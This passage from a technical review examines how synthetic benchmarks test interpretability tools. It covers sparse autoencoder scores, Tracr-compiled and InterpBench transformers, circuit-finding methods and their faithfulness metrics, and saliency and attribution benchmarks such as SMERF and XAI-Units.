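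This test takes little work because the tester already has the right answer and only has to run the score on it once, with no training and no panel of autoencoders. It works for any proxy score and any kind of planted structure. It resembles the earlier exercise with μ, where the correct program failed a faulty test. The test can only reject a score, though. A score that gives every autoencoder the same number would pass, because it never ranks the oracle below anything, so a tester should also run the score on a deliberately bad answer and check that the oracle does clearly better.

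Variance explained seems to fail the oracle test as well. Of the 34 features that are on in an average activation, about 25 are among the 4,096 most common. The oracle reproduces those perfectly and omits the rest, so by a rough calculation it explains about three-quarters of the variance. The matching pursuit autoencoder explains 84 percent, and JumpReLU and BatchTopK explain about 80. These autoencoders can beat the oracle because their directions can tilt towards features that have no latent of their own.

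### Changing what is planted

Chanin repeated the audit on three variants of the synthetic data. SCR's rank correlation with MCC was +0.65 on the standard data. It rose to +0.90 when feature strengths varied 2.5 times as much, but fell to +0.30 when features fired half as often and to −0.10 when they fired 1.5 times as often. A tester who had used only the high-variation data would have concluded that SCR was an excellent score.

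Chanin seems to overstate the case in saying that the range is far beyond what noise in the choice of tasks can explain. Each variant had only five trained autoencoders and a single random set of tasks, and with five items, the rank correlation between two unrelated orderings has a standard deviation of 0.5. Chanin also acknowledges, among the limitations, that the differences partly reflect noise. The variants are better evidence that the SCR results are unstable than that any particular variant reverses them.

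When Chanin included the oracle and the bad autoencoders, TPP's correlation with MCC on learnable features was +0.18 on the standard data and between +0.65 and +0.77 on the variants. Including these extremes inflates the correlations, since almost any score separates an oracle from random weights, but the results still weaken the case against TPP. Sparse probing's negative controls worked as intended on the standard data but reached correlations of about +0.7 on two variants, probably because the autoencoders' latents carried indirect information about features they lacked the capacity to represent.

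Evidence from a real model supports the verdict on both scores, TPP and SCR. Chanin trained four autoencoders on Gemma 2 and computed the scores at intervals during training. With *N* = 500, both scores fell as training went on. SCR also fell for two of the four autoencoders at its usual setting. More training should not make an autoencoder worse, and checking whether a score falls during training requires no planted features.

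### Does failure here predict failure on real models?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a "lower-bound test". Autoencoders are built on the assumptions that features are directions and that activations are sums of them. The synthetic data satisfies both assumptions by construction, so a design that fails on it has "little hope" on a language model. They conclude that the bottleneck is the autoencoders, not the assumption about how models represent features.

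The argument works if the synthetic data are easier than real activations in every way that matters. They are clearly easier in one respect, because some features of real models don't lie along single directions. But they may be harder in others. Overlap between features grows very slowly with the number of features and shrinks as the number of dimensions rises, roughly as

√(ln *N* / *D*)

for *N* features in *D* dimensions. By Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own calculation, even ten trillion features would have less overlap in 6,000 dimensions than their 16,384 have in 768. They chose the setting to resemble a billion features in a model the size of Gemma 2's 2-billion-parameter version, which is small by current standards. A design that fails because of superposition noise in the benchmark might therefore do better on a larger model, although the noise also depends on how many features are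 on at once, and nobody knows that number for a real model.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they don't know the right number of features, strength of correlation, depth of hierarchy or amount of superposition. They varied several of these settings, and Matryoshka usually stayed ahead on MCC and F1. One exception was data with highly variable feature strengths, where the standard design, otherwise among the worst, had the best MCC for reasons they don't know. In simulation-based calibration terms, the benchmark uses one draw from a prior that nobody has specified. The spread across training runs is tiny, about 0.002 for Matryoshka's F1, but it doesn't include the uncertainty about what to plant, only the randomness of training.

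Some of the shortfall in MCC arises because the autoencoder is narrow. It is expected to find 4,096 clean directions but is trained to reduce reconstruction error on 16,384 features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that real autoencoders face the same mismatch, so coping with it is the problem to solve. That is reasonable if the goal is to design better autoencoders, but it is less helpful for diagnosis, because a low MCC could come from a poor design, an objective that favours mixed directions, or both. Korznikov and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by giving their autoencoders enough latents, and most of the designs still failed.

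Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also argue that the benchmark reproduces patterns from language models. In language models too, Matryoshka autoencoders do well on SAEBench despite poor reconstruction, matching pursuit does the opposite, JumpReLU and BatchTopK are nearly equal, and supervised probes beat autoencoders. Allowing more latents to fire raises recall and lowers precision in both the benchmark and language models. These matches show that correlated, nested and overlapping features are enough to produce the patterns, though the patterns may have other causes in language models. The matches are also weak evidence that the chosen settings are realistic, because most of the patterns survived when the settings changed. SAEBench also includes TPP and SCR, so part of the agreement is with scores that Chanin later advised people not to use.

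Success on the benchmark needs even more caution than failure, since a design can do well on synthetic activations that lack some troublesome property of real ones. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) identifies one such property. With identical settings, almost none of an autoencoder's latents were dead (never active on any input) for GPT-2, but 72 percent were dead for AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structure. The cause was a few dimensions with large, nearly constant values, which push some latents permanently below zero before training starts. SynthSAEBench has only a small constant offset, of length 0.5 in activations of length 28, so it would not reveal the problem.

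Simon and colleagues used synthetic data differently. They measured the severity of the problem as γ, the size of the average activation divided by the size of the variation around it. From this they derived the share of latents that should be stuck below zero at the start of training:

Φ(−*C*/γ)

where Φ is the share of a standard normal curve below a given point and *C* is about 4.26 for 100,000 inputs. The share is practically zero when γ is 1 and about 39 percent when it is 15, roughly the value for AlphaFold3. They planted offsets of different sizes in synthetic activations and found that the formula fitted closely. Then they measured γ in 454 layers of real models, where its rank correlation with the share of latents stuck below zero was 0.82. Subtracting the average activation before training, which the explanation implies should help, reduced the share of AlphaFold3 latents that were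 dead at the start for any reason from 98 percent to under 5.

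## Circuits planted in a network's weights

Testing a circuit finder requires a working network with a known circuit, because synthetic activations involve no computation. The tester can either compile such a network from a program or train one to implement the circuit.

### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text, and every layer reads these lists and adds its results to them. Attention layers move information between positions, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each position separately.

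The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations roughly match these layers. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position, like an MLP layer. A "select" operation determines which positions each position reads from, and an "aggregate" operation averages the values at those positions. Together, these two operations correspond to an attention head.

This very small program computes, at each position, what share of the tokens so far are the letter x:

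```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the input "xacx", it gives:

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr compiles the program in six steps:

1. It draws a graph of the program, in which `is_x` depends on the tokens and `frac_prevs` depends on `is_x` and the positions.
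2. It lists the values that each variable could take. With inputs of at most three tokens, for example, `frac_prevs` can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1.
3. It translates each operation separately. `is_x` becomes an MLP that works as a lookup table, and `frac_prevs` becomes an attention head.
4. It assigns these parts to layers, so that `is_x` is ready before the head needs it.
5. It reserves separate directions for each variable, at right angles to all the others.
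6. It fills in the weight matrices.

The resulting network has 14 numbers per position. Twelve describe the input, one holds `is_x` and one holds `frac_prevs`. It has four layers, alternating between attention and MLP. The first and last do nothing and are there only because the architecture has to start with attention and end with an MLP. The first MLP writes `is_x`. The second attention layer then gives equal weight to every position so far, so at the letter c it computes (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3.

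The tester now knows the whole circuit, one MLP and one attention head, but a tool could find it just by listing the layers whose weights aren't all zero. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) object that compiled networks have mostly zero weights and activations and no features in superposition. A method tuned on such networks might not work on trained ones.

Lindner and colleagues concede that their networks may not be realistic, though training could in principle produce the same weights. They also tried compressing the 14 numbers into fewer, which adds superposition. But Gupta and colleagues point out that components that did nothing before compression still do nothing afterward.

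### Training a network to follow a diagram

In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) start from a causal diagram, which shows a few variables and how each depends on the others. They assign each variable to a part of a network, then train the network so that those parts behave like the variables. They call this interchange intervention training.

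An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base *b* and a source *s*. The network processes *b*, but the part assigned to a variable *V* gets the activations it would have had on *s*. The trainer makes the same swap in the diagram, setting *V* to its value for *s* and working out the answer. Writing *N*(*b*; *V* ← *s*) for the network's output after the swap and *D*(*b*; *V* ← *s*) for the diagram's, training minimises

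Σ Loss(*D*(*b*; *V* ← *s*), *N*(*b*; *V* ← *s*))

over pairs of inputs.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that should output "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. It has two hidden units:

*h*₁ = 0.45*x*₁ + 0.05*x*₂

*h*₂ = 0.05*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂

The network outputs "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is greater than 1. The sum is 1.05 when both inputs are 1 and at most 0.55 otherwise, so it is correct on all four possible inputs.

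In the diagram, *V*₁ is a copy of the first input, *V*₂ is a copy of the second, and the output is "true" if both are 1. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0), swapping *V*₁ gives the diagram *V*₁ = 1 from the source and *V*₂ = 1 from the base, so it outputs "true". The corresponding swap in the network gives *h*₁ = 0.45 from the source and *h*₂ = 0.5 from the base. These add up to 0.95, so the network outputs "false".

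There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two variables to swap, which makes 32 tests. The network fails 6 of them, so its interchange intervention accuracy is 26/32, or 81.25 percent, although its ordinary accuracy is perfect. A single training update on one such pair raised the two main weights to about 0.50 and 0.55 and lowered the threshold slightly. The network then passed all 32 tests.

Even so, *h*₁ still contains 0.05 times the second input, which has no counterpart in the diagram. The accuracy only measures whether the output lands on the right side of the threshold. Geiger and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for a loss of exactly zero, but they don't expect training to reach zero. The swap also left the network with *h*₁ = 0.45 and *h*₂ = 0.5, a combination that no real input produces. Every test that swaps or removes activations risks creating such a state.

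### Penalising influence from outside the circuit

Interchange intervention training never intervenes on the parts of a network that have no counterpart in the diagram. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a network that should compute 3*x* + 2 and has three components, only one of which is supposed to belong to the circuit. Suppose that component outputs 3*x* + 2 and the other two output *x* and −*x*. The extra outputs cancel, even when the trainer swaps the output of the circuit's component, so the network passes every test. Yet changing either of the other components alone would change the network's answer. A tool that reported all three components would arguably be right, but the tester would mark two of them as errors.

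Strict interchange intervention training adds a penalty for this. It uses three losses, where *y* is the correct answer for *b*:

- **Behaviour:** Loss(*y*, *N*(*b*)). The untouched network should give the right answer.
- **Interchange:** Loss(*D*(*b*; *V* ← *s*), *N*(*b*; *V* ← *s*)). Swapping a part of the circuit should have the effect that the diagram predicts.
- **Strictness:** Loss(*y*, *N*(*b*; *U* ← *s*)), where *U* is a component outside the circuit. Swapping it should change nothing.

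In the example, swapping the component that outputs *x* would turn the answer into 3*b* + 2 + *s* − *b*, which the strictness loss penalises whenever *s* and *b* differ.

Swapping one outside component at a time allows backups, components that take over only when another is disturbed. Gupta and colleagues therefore used a later version of the method for most of their networks. It selects each outside component with 50 percent probability and swaps all the selected ones at once.

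Both versions leave one gap. An outside component that adds 5 to the output on every input passes the strictness test, because its activation is the same for *b* and *s*. The rest of the network can come to depend on that 5, so setting the component to zero later may change the answers.

### The InterpBench networks

The InterpBench collection now has 86 small transformers trained this way. Of these, 85 follow programs compiled with Tracr. GPT-4 helped write 26 of the programs, and the other 59 come from an existing collection called TracrBench. The remaining network follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had proposed to explain how GPT-2 small identifies who receives the drink in sentences like the one about Mary and John.

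For each program, Gupta and colleagues used the compiled network as the diagram and trained a new network to follow it. The new network has up to four attention heads per layer, while the compiled one usually has one or two, so some heads fall outside the circuit. They assigned the circuit's heads to randomly chosen heads in the same layer of the new network. Training usually took between one and eight hours on a single graphics processor.

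The tasks include removing repeated tokens, spotting spam keywords and classifying words by how often they occur. Many of the programs added later apply a fixed function, such as a square root or a cosine, to each number separately, so they don't need attention. An average over all 86 networks would therefore give a lot of weight to very simple circuits.

Gupta and colleagues evaluated 16 of the networks, plus the one for GPT-2's task, by swapping each component in turn. Swapping a component outside the circuit rarely changed the answer, at most 9 percent of the time, in the network that computes the share of x's. In most of the networks, swapping a component inside the circuit changed the answer every time. In networks trained without the strictness loss, some components outside the circuit had large effects.

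When components outside the circuit were ablated one at a time, replacing a component's activation with its average was almost as harmless as swapping it, but setting it to zero was sometimes harmful. In one network, which compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, zeroing a typical component outside the circuit changed the answer 75 percent of the time.

Replacing all the components outside the planted circuit with their averages at once also made the networks less accurate. The planted circuit alone then gave the right answer between 63 and 100 percent of the time on the 14 classification tasks, with the 63 percent coming from a network that only has to copy its input. On the two tasks with numerical outputs, the circuit was within 0.05 of the right answer 53 percent of the time on one and never on the other. So a planted circuit can score poorly on a common measure of faithfulness,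 much as a perfect dictionary ranked below trained ones on one of the proxy scores for autoencoders. Gupta and colleagues suggest that these ablations push the activations outside their normal range, but they also allow that the planted circuits may not be entirely correct.

### Do the weights look natural?

Gupta and colleagues compared their networks with "natural" ones, which they trained on the same tasks in the ordinary way. For the task of computing the share of x's, they made histograms of the weights and measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The natural network's histogram differed from the InterpBench network's by 0.16 and from the compiled network's by 6.87.

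That answers the most obvious objection to compiled networks, but it is weak evidence that they are realistic, because shuffling the weights in a matrix would leave its histogram unchanged and destroy whatever the matrix computes.

Gupta and colleagues made a more relevant comparison using ACDC, a circuit finder that tests connections one by one and removes those that make little difference. They ran it at many thresholds, ablated the components it rejected and recorded the network's remaining accuracy. Averaged over five tasks, the results for InterpBench networks correlated at 0.80 with those for natural networks, compared with 0.57 for compiled networks. The planted circuit was also harder for ACDC to find in most InterpBench networks than in the compiled ones.

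The natural networks in this comparison are as small as the planted ones and do only one task. The comparison shows that strict training produces something close to an ordinary small network, but we can infer little from it about large language models, which do many things at once with the same weights.

### How the circuit finders ranked

Gupta and colleagues compared ACDC with four other methods. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once. A variant, EAP-IG, averages gradients taken at several points, which makes the estimate more reliable. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep, and an edgewise version of it learns which connections to keep.

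They scored each method by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen real connection above a randomly chosen false one. ACDC did best overall:

| Method | Chance that ACDC scores higher | *p*-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 56% | 0.099 |
| Edgewise subnetwork probing | 54% | 0.028 |
| Subnetwork probing | 74% | 0.0004 |
| EAP | 91% | 0.00006 |

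The left-hand figures compare ACDC's score on one randomly chosen network with the other method's score on another. Gupta and colleagues name a test for unpaired samples, but the *p*-values fit a paired test, which is appropriate because every method runs on the same 16 networks. They conclude that ACDC beats edgewise probing and is indistinguishable from EAP-IG. The evidence for treating edgewise probing and EAP-IG differently is weak, since a *p*-value of 0.028 would not be significant after correcting for the ten comparisons they made. The results for EAP and ordinary subnetwork probing are much clearer.

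An earlier comparison, based on circuits that people had worked out by hand, found ACDC and subnetwork probing about equally good. But these circuits are a questionable standard for judging such tools. When Gupta and colleagues swapped activations in GPT-2 small, some heads outside the published circuit for the Mary and John task had larger effects than some heads inside it.

InterpBench may, however, be biased against methods that rely on gradients, such as EAP and subnetwork probing. Its networks have very small gradients, possibly because they were trained until they passed every swap test, and ordinary networks might not have this problem. Gupta and colleagues expect a method that fails on InterpBench to fail on the largest language models too. Like the similar argument for SynthSAEBench, this assumes that the planted networks are easier to analyze, but they may be harder for gradient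 methods.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses InterpBench to test CircuitLasso, which looks for circuits without intervening on the network. CircuitLasso records activations on many inputs, uses linear regression to predict each component's activations from those of earlier components, and penalises the total size of the coefficients so that most become zero. The connections with nonzero coefficients form the circuit.

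Yin and colleagues counted each method's errors, both real connections missed and false ones added. Over the 16 main networks and the one for GPT-2's task, CircuitLasso averaged 3.16 errors and 16 seconds per network, EAP-IG averaged 2.98 errors and 49 seconds, and EAP averaged 3.61 errors and 34 seconds. They conclude that CircuitLasso is about as accurate as the best existing method and three times as fast.

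The comparison lacks a baseline. By Yin and colleagues' count, the 16 main networks have between 2 and 8 real connections each, with an average of 3.31, so a program that always returned an empty circuit would average 3.31 errors per network. On the same networks, CircuitLasso averaged 2.35 errors, EAP-IG 2.19 and EAP 3.08. CircuitLasso made more errors than the empty circuit would on three networks and the same number on two.

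Most of the errors were missed connections. CircuitLasso missed 1.90 per network, finding about 43 percent of the real ones, while EAP-IG found about 50 percent. The two methods do perform similarly, but neither recovers circuits reliably, even in tiny networks built to contain them. A method can rank connections well and still do badly here, because counting errors also requires choosing a cutoff for which connections to include in the circuit.

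### When the score prefers the worse circuit

For a language model, researchers can't count a circuit's errors, so they choose between circuits by their faithfulness scores. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is a good way to choose. They used ten InterpBench networks and four tasks for which researchers had published circuits in pretrained language models. Three of these tasks use GPT-2 small: the Mary and John task, choosing a later year, and completing acronyms. The fourth uses a four-layer model that completes the documentation of Python functions.

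Their main faithfulness score, *F*, is the negative KL divergence between the output probabilities of the intact model and those of the circuit with everything else ablated, averaged over 100 prompts. Higher is better. They compared it with a measure of behaviour, *Q*, the share of answers on 100 fresh prompts that match the intact model's. For the task with years, *Q* is instead the share of answers that name a later year. To measure *Q*, they always used resampling, which replaces the signals outside the circuit with those from other prompts.

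Suppose two circuits have the same size, and *B* behaves better than *W*. The score misranks them if

*Q*(*B*) > *Q*(*W*) but *F*(*W*) > *F*(*B*).

Geng and colleagues made their own candidate circuits to test the score separately from the methods that search for circuits. They replaced connections (or whole attention heads, in the acronym task) in each known or published circuit with others from outside it, varying the number replaced from one to three-quarters of the total.

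The most striking failure was on InterpBench task 93, in which the network swaps neighbouring elements of a list. The known circuit matches the intact network on 99.9 percent of answers. Under zero ablation, a worse-behaving candidate scored higher than the known circuit in 129 of 180 comparisons, and those candidates' *Q* was 61 percentage points lower on average. The 30 candidates in which Geng and colleagues had replaced three-quarters of the connections matched only about 11 percent of answers, yet all of them scored higher than the known circuit.

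This seems to be mainly a fault of zero ablation. With the same candidates, the score misranked 2 of the 180 pairs under resampling and none under mean ablation. This explanation also fits the gap in strict training, which allows components outside the circuit to make constant contributions that zeroing removes. Without those contributions, the known circuit may give confident wrong answers, which KL divergence penalizes more heavily than vague ones. Zero ablation also did badly on some of the language-model tasks, though. On the task of choosing a later year, the score misranked 53 percent of the pairs of edited circuits under zero ablation, compared with 4 percent under resampling.

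### Misranking among discovered circuits

Geng and colleagues then ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and edgewise subnetwork probing 30 times each on all 14 tasks, and compared circuits of equal size that the same method had found for the same task. On the four language-model tasks, with resampling for both *F* and *Q*, the score preferred the worse-behaving circuit in between 13.2 and 24.4 percent of pairs:

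| Method | Pairs misranked | Average loss in *Q* when misranked |
|---|---|---|
| Edgewise subnetwork probing | 13.2% | 1.96 points |
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 points |

When Geng and colleagues pooled the methods, they found similar misranking rates for two other common scores, which are based on differences in logits (the model's raw outputs) and in probabilities. EAP's circuits also had a lower average *Q* than EAP-IG's on three of the four language-model tasks, so InterpBench's small gradients are probably not the only reason EAP ranked low on that benchmark.

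The losses in the table are small, with a median of 0.67 points, and many of these pairs may hardly differ in quality. On most of these tasks, *Q* is computed from 300 answers (100 prompts, each with three sets of replacement signals), so 0.67 points is a difference of two answers. If two circuits are equally good, chance decides which one looks better on each set of prompts, and *F* and *Q* will disagree about half the time. Intervals around the scores, like those discussed earlier for ablation effects, would show how many pairs really differ. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs involved a loss of at least 5 points. Under zero ablation, 506 of 2,192 did, which is harder to attribute to chance.

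Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion, in which an ablation alters the inputs to the components inside a circuit. The circuit may then score well because it works on the altered inputs, rather than because it does what the intact model does. The tiny network with two hidden units shows how this can happen, since its correct answers depended on small contributions that a swap removed.

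To test this explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the loss was at least half a point and the score was wrong on both sets of prompts. For each pair, they restored some of the signals outside the circuits to their values in the intact model and recomputed the score. They tried up to 50 selections of signals per pair on one set of prompts, then checked the successful ones on the other. In 96 of the 100 cases, at least one selection corrected the ranking on both sets. In 60 cases, it was enough to restore about 5 percent of the groups of signals, typically the inputs to a single component.

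This shows that the surrounding signals can determine which circuit the score ranks higher. It is weaker evidence that distorted signals caused the original mistakes, because 50 attempts give many chances to reverse a close ranking. Geng and colleagues didn't run matched random controls. A useful control would be to apply the same search to pairs that the score had ranked correctly. If restoring signals made most of those rankings wrong, the 96 reversals would show only that the rankings are easy to reverse.

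### Behaviour is not overlap

The study's yardstick, *Q*, is also an ablation score. It measures how well a circuit performs when resampled signals replace everything outside it, so the same problem that distorts *F* can distort *Q*. Under resampling, the two scores differ only in their prompts and in whether they compare answers or probabilities. On the Python documentation task, the published circuit has a *Q* of only 34 percent, which could mean that the circuit is incomplete, that resampling disrupts it, or both.

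*Q* also doesn't measure how much of the planted circuit a candidate contains. In InterpBench task 111, the correct output is the last element of a list followed by zeros. When Geng and colleagues replaced three-quarters of the known circuit's connections, *Q* fell only from 97 to 90 percent. A circuit that always output zero would get at least eight of the nine scored positions in each prompt right, or 89 percent.

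*Q* also fails on the planted circuit itself. On nine of the ten InterpBench tasks, the circuits that EAP-IG found had a higher average *Q* than the planted circuit, and on the other task they tied. Some of them may be different circuits that do the same job, but a measure that usually scores them higher than the planted circuit can't show whether a tool has recovered the planted one.

Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's outputs without being the mechanism, and they describe their result as a failure relative to behaviour. For the InterpBench networks, they could also have measured each candidate's overlap with the known circuit, since they chose how many planted connections each edited candidate kept. On task 93, overlap would have supported their verdict, because every candidate that beat the known circuit contained less of it. Under resampling, they report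 50 misrankings in 1,769 comparisons between a known InterpBench circuit and an edited one. That count excludes every pair in which both *F* and *Q* preferred the edited circuit, which would also count as errors if judged by overlap.

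## When the planted answer is not the only right one

Scoring a tool by how much of a planted structure it finds assumes that no other answer is equally good. But a network may not use the structure that researchers put in its training data, several circuits may compute the same function, and a concept may have both a general and a detailed description. In such cases, a tool can score poorly for a defensible answer or well for a bad reason.

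### Structure in the data, structure in the network

Feature attribution methods score each input to a network, such as a pixel or a blood test result, by how much it contributed to the answer. Those for images are called saliency methods. A common test of these is whether they highlight the object the network learned to recognise.

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, point out that a network trained to recognise baseball bats might rely on a player and a glove instead. A saliency method that highlighted the glove would then describe the network correctly but fail a test that expects it to highlight the bat.

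Their benchmark, SMERF, controls what the network relies on. Each image has a black background and up to three white objects in random places: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. This gives 12 combinations, since any of the objects can be absent. The experimenters choose a rule, label the images accordingly and train a network on every combination that the rule covers. Under one rule, the label is 1 only if both boxes are present. Under another, the label depends on the small box if the large box is present, and on the letter otherwise.

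The objects occur in so many combinations that the network can't use the letter as a stand-in for the boxes. Kim and colleagues then check the trained network on new images, including pairs that differ in only one object. If removing a box changes the answer and removing the letter never does, the network relies on the boxes. This doesn't show how the network processes the boxes, but a saliency method isn't meant to show that either.

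They tested ten leading methods on seven rules, and counted a method as successful if more than half of its attribution fell on the objects that mattered. When the rule involved one object, most methods succeeded on average, though they did worse when the image also contained irrelevant objects. When the rule involved several objects, every method's average fell, and only one method succeeded on every combination it faced, and it did so for only one rule. Integrated Gradients, one of the best methods, highlighted nearly all the objects whichever rule the network followed, so a user could not have inferred the rule from its output. Scores fell further when the backgrounds were photographs of baseball stadiums.

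### An input that contains only noise

Even when testers know how a network behaves, they may disagree about which inputs are important. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a simple example with two inputs:

*x*₁ = *s* + *d*

*x*₂ = *d*

The network has to predict the signal *s*, and *d* is noise unrelated to *s*. The best predictor is *x*₁ − *x*₂, which recovers *s* exactly, even though *x*₂ alone carries no information about *s*. Statisticians call an input like *x*₂ a suppressor because it helps only by cancelling noise in another input.

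Suppose the noise has nine times the variance of the signal. Without *x*₂, the best linear estimate of *s* is 0.1*x*₁, which leaves 90 percent of the signal's variance unexplained. Subtracting *x*₂ from *x*₁ recovers *s* exactly. If *s* is 3 and *d* is 5, the network outputs 8 − 5 = 3, and replacing *x*₂ with its average of zero changes the output to 8. An ablation test would therefore show that *x*₂ is essential, although its correlation with the target is zero.

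*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives a medical example in which a patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. By the paper's formula, a healthy patient who ate 20 grams of carbohydrate would have a reading of about 93, and a patient with diabetes about 133. After 100 grams, the readings would be about 125 and 165. A reading of 130 therefore suggests diabetes after a small breakfast but not after a large one, so a good predictor uses both numbers. Shapley values, a popular attribution method, average an input's contribution over every set of other inputs it could join. In this example, they count carbohydrate as evidence against diabetes, and a careless reader might conclude that a big breakfast protects against the disease.

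Some researchers hold that an input is important only if it is statistically associated with the target. XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of synthetic images containing small planted shapes, follows this definition and counts credit for a suppressor as an error. Many methods fail by that standard. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) works out the attributions for a two-input problem and finds that several methods credit the suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) warns that such explanations can lead people to change things that have no effect on the target, such as breakfast in the diabetes example. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* proposes PatternLocal, a method that reduces the credit for suppressors and did better than other methods on XAI-TRIS.

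The opposing view is that an explanation of a network should include whatever the network uses. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice depends on the purpose. An applicant rejected by a credit model needs to know what the model responds to, while a biologist may only be using a model to learn about a disease.

The association rule also needs an exception for inputs that matter only in combination. If two inputs are independent coin flips and the target is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, neither input alone is associated with the target, but together they determine it. XAI-TRIS allows for this by also accepting inputs that are related to the target by construction. Martin and Haufe raise the same problem. (The example they print, the product of two inputs that are each 0 or 1, doesn't illustrate it, because each input alone is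 informative.)

Their solution is to measure an input's importance while setting the other inputs by intervention instead of only observing them. If someone sets the glucose reading artificially, it no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, so knowing about breakfast doesn't help predict diabetes and carbohydrate gets no credit. This method requires a causal diagram of the real situation. It gives the right answer about diabetes, but a network that uses both inputs would still change its prediction if someone edited the breakfast entry.

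The view that *x*₂ counts seems right for testing interpretability tools, because these tools are meant to show what a network computes. Another reason is that the association rule would give full marks to a program that ignored the network and only computed each input's correlation with the target. Such a program would credit *x*₁ and not *x*₂ even if the network's weights were random.

### Networks with a known mechanism

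Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, set the weights of small networks by hand to avoid doubts about what each network uses. Each network isolates one kind of behaviour, as a unit test in software isolates one function. One network computes a weighted sum, in another some inputs cancel others, and in a third one input determines how much weight another gets. They also trained ordinary networks on the same data for comparison.

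One of the handmade networks, a classifier in which some inputs cannot affect the answer, exposed a fault in Captum, a popular software library. Captum's version of DeepLIFT, a common attribution method, gave those inputs so much credit that its average error was 62.9. Captum was applying a normalisation step in the wrong place, and correcting this reduced the error to zero. On the trained networks the faulty version had an error of 0.002, so a tester using only those networks would probably have missed the problem.

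Handmade networks can also be unrepresentative of trained networks. When inputs cancelled each other, DeepLIFT's mean squared error was 0.175 on the handmade networks and 0.061 on the trained ones. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many units, whereas in a handmade network it happens in a few units whose gradients drop to zero.

They also trained networks to recognise shapes on textured backgrounds. When every shape appeared equally often on every background, three attribution methods applied to a convolutional network placed about 95 percent of the importance inside the shape. When some shapes usually came with particular backgrounds, the figure fell to about 50 percent, probably because the network had learned to use the background. If so, the methods were right to highlight it, and scoring them only by how the images were built would have wrongly counted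 this as an error.

Even when a network's mechanism is fully known, there can be more than one right way to divide the credit among its inputs. Suppose a network outputs 1 only if two inputs are both 1. Setting either input to zero removes the whole output, so an ablation test gives each a credit of 1. Shapley values give each ½, so that the credits add up to the output. The correct answers in XAI-Units come from replacing inputs with a baseline value, usually zero, so a method that follows another convention may be scored unfairly. But some differences in score are due to inaccuracy. KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling both estimate Shapley values, yet on the handmade cancelling networks KernelSHAP had an error of 0.470 and Shapley value sampling had an error of 0.055.

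### Many circuits for one function

There is a similar problem with tools that find circuits inside a network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could check every possible circuit. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each and 18 connections. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 gave the right answer on all the test data.

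They then looked for ways to interpret the units of each of these circuits as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the units' activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, from an algorithm to the network. One way to compute XOR is to check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then output 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Another is to check for A without B and for B without A, then output 1 if either is true. When both inputs are 1, both checks are true in the first algorithm and false in the second, so the two describe different computations. The researchers took two candidate algorithms, searched for groups of units that responded to interchange interventions exactly as an algorithm's variables would, and found 159 perfect matches,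 with some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced both numbers. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues could search only the last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits.

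These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. Two circuits count as different even if they differ only by a harmless extra connection, and XOR has only four possible inputs (apart from added noise), so the test is easy to pass. On the other hand, the search for interpretations left out gates that are spread over several units. Méloux and colleagues also found that preferring the simplest explanation could not single out one answer.

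In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 by penalising each new search for reusing connections from earlier ones. For the task with Mary and John, they found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each chose the right name on every prompt when run alone. The two shared 96 connections, while random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. Twenty circuits found with this penalty had only 11 connections in common. Chen and colleagues object that benchmarks like InterpBench are built on the assumption that only one circuit is correct.

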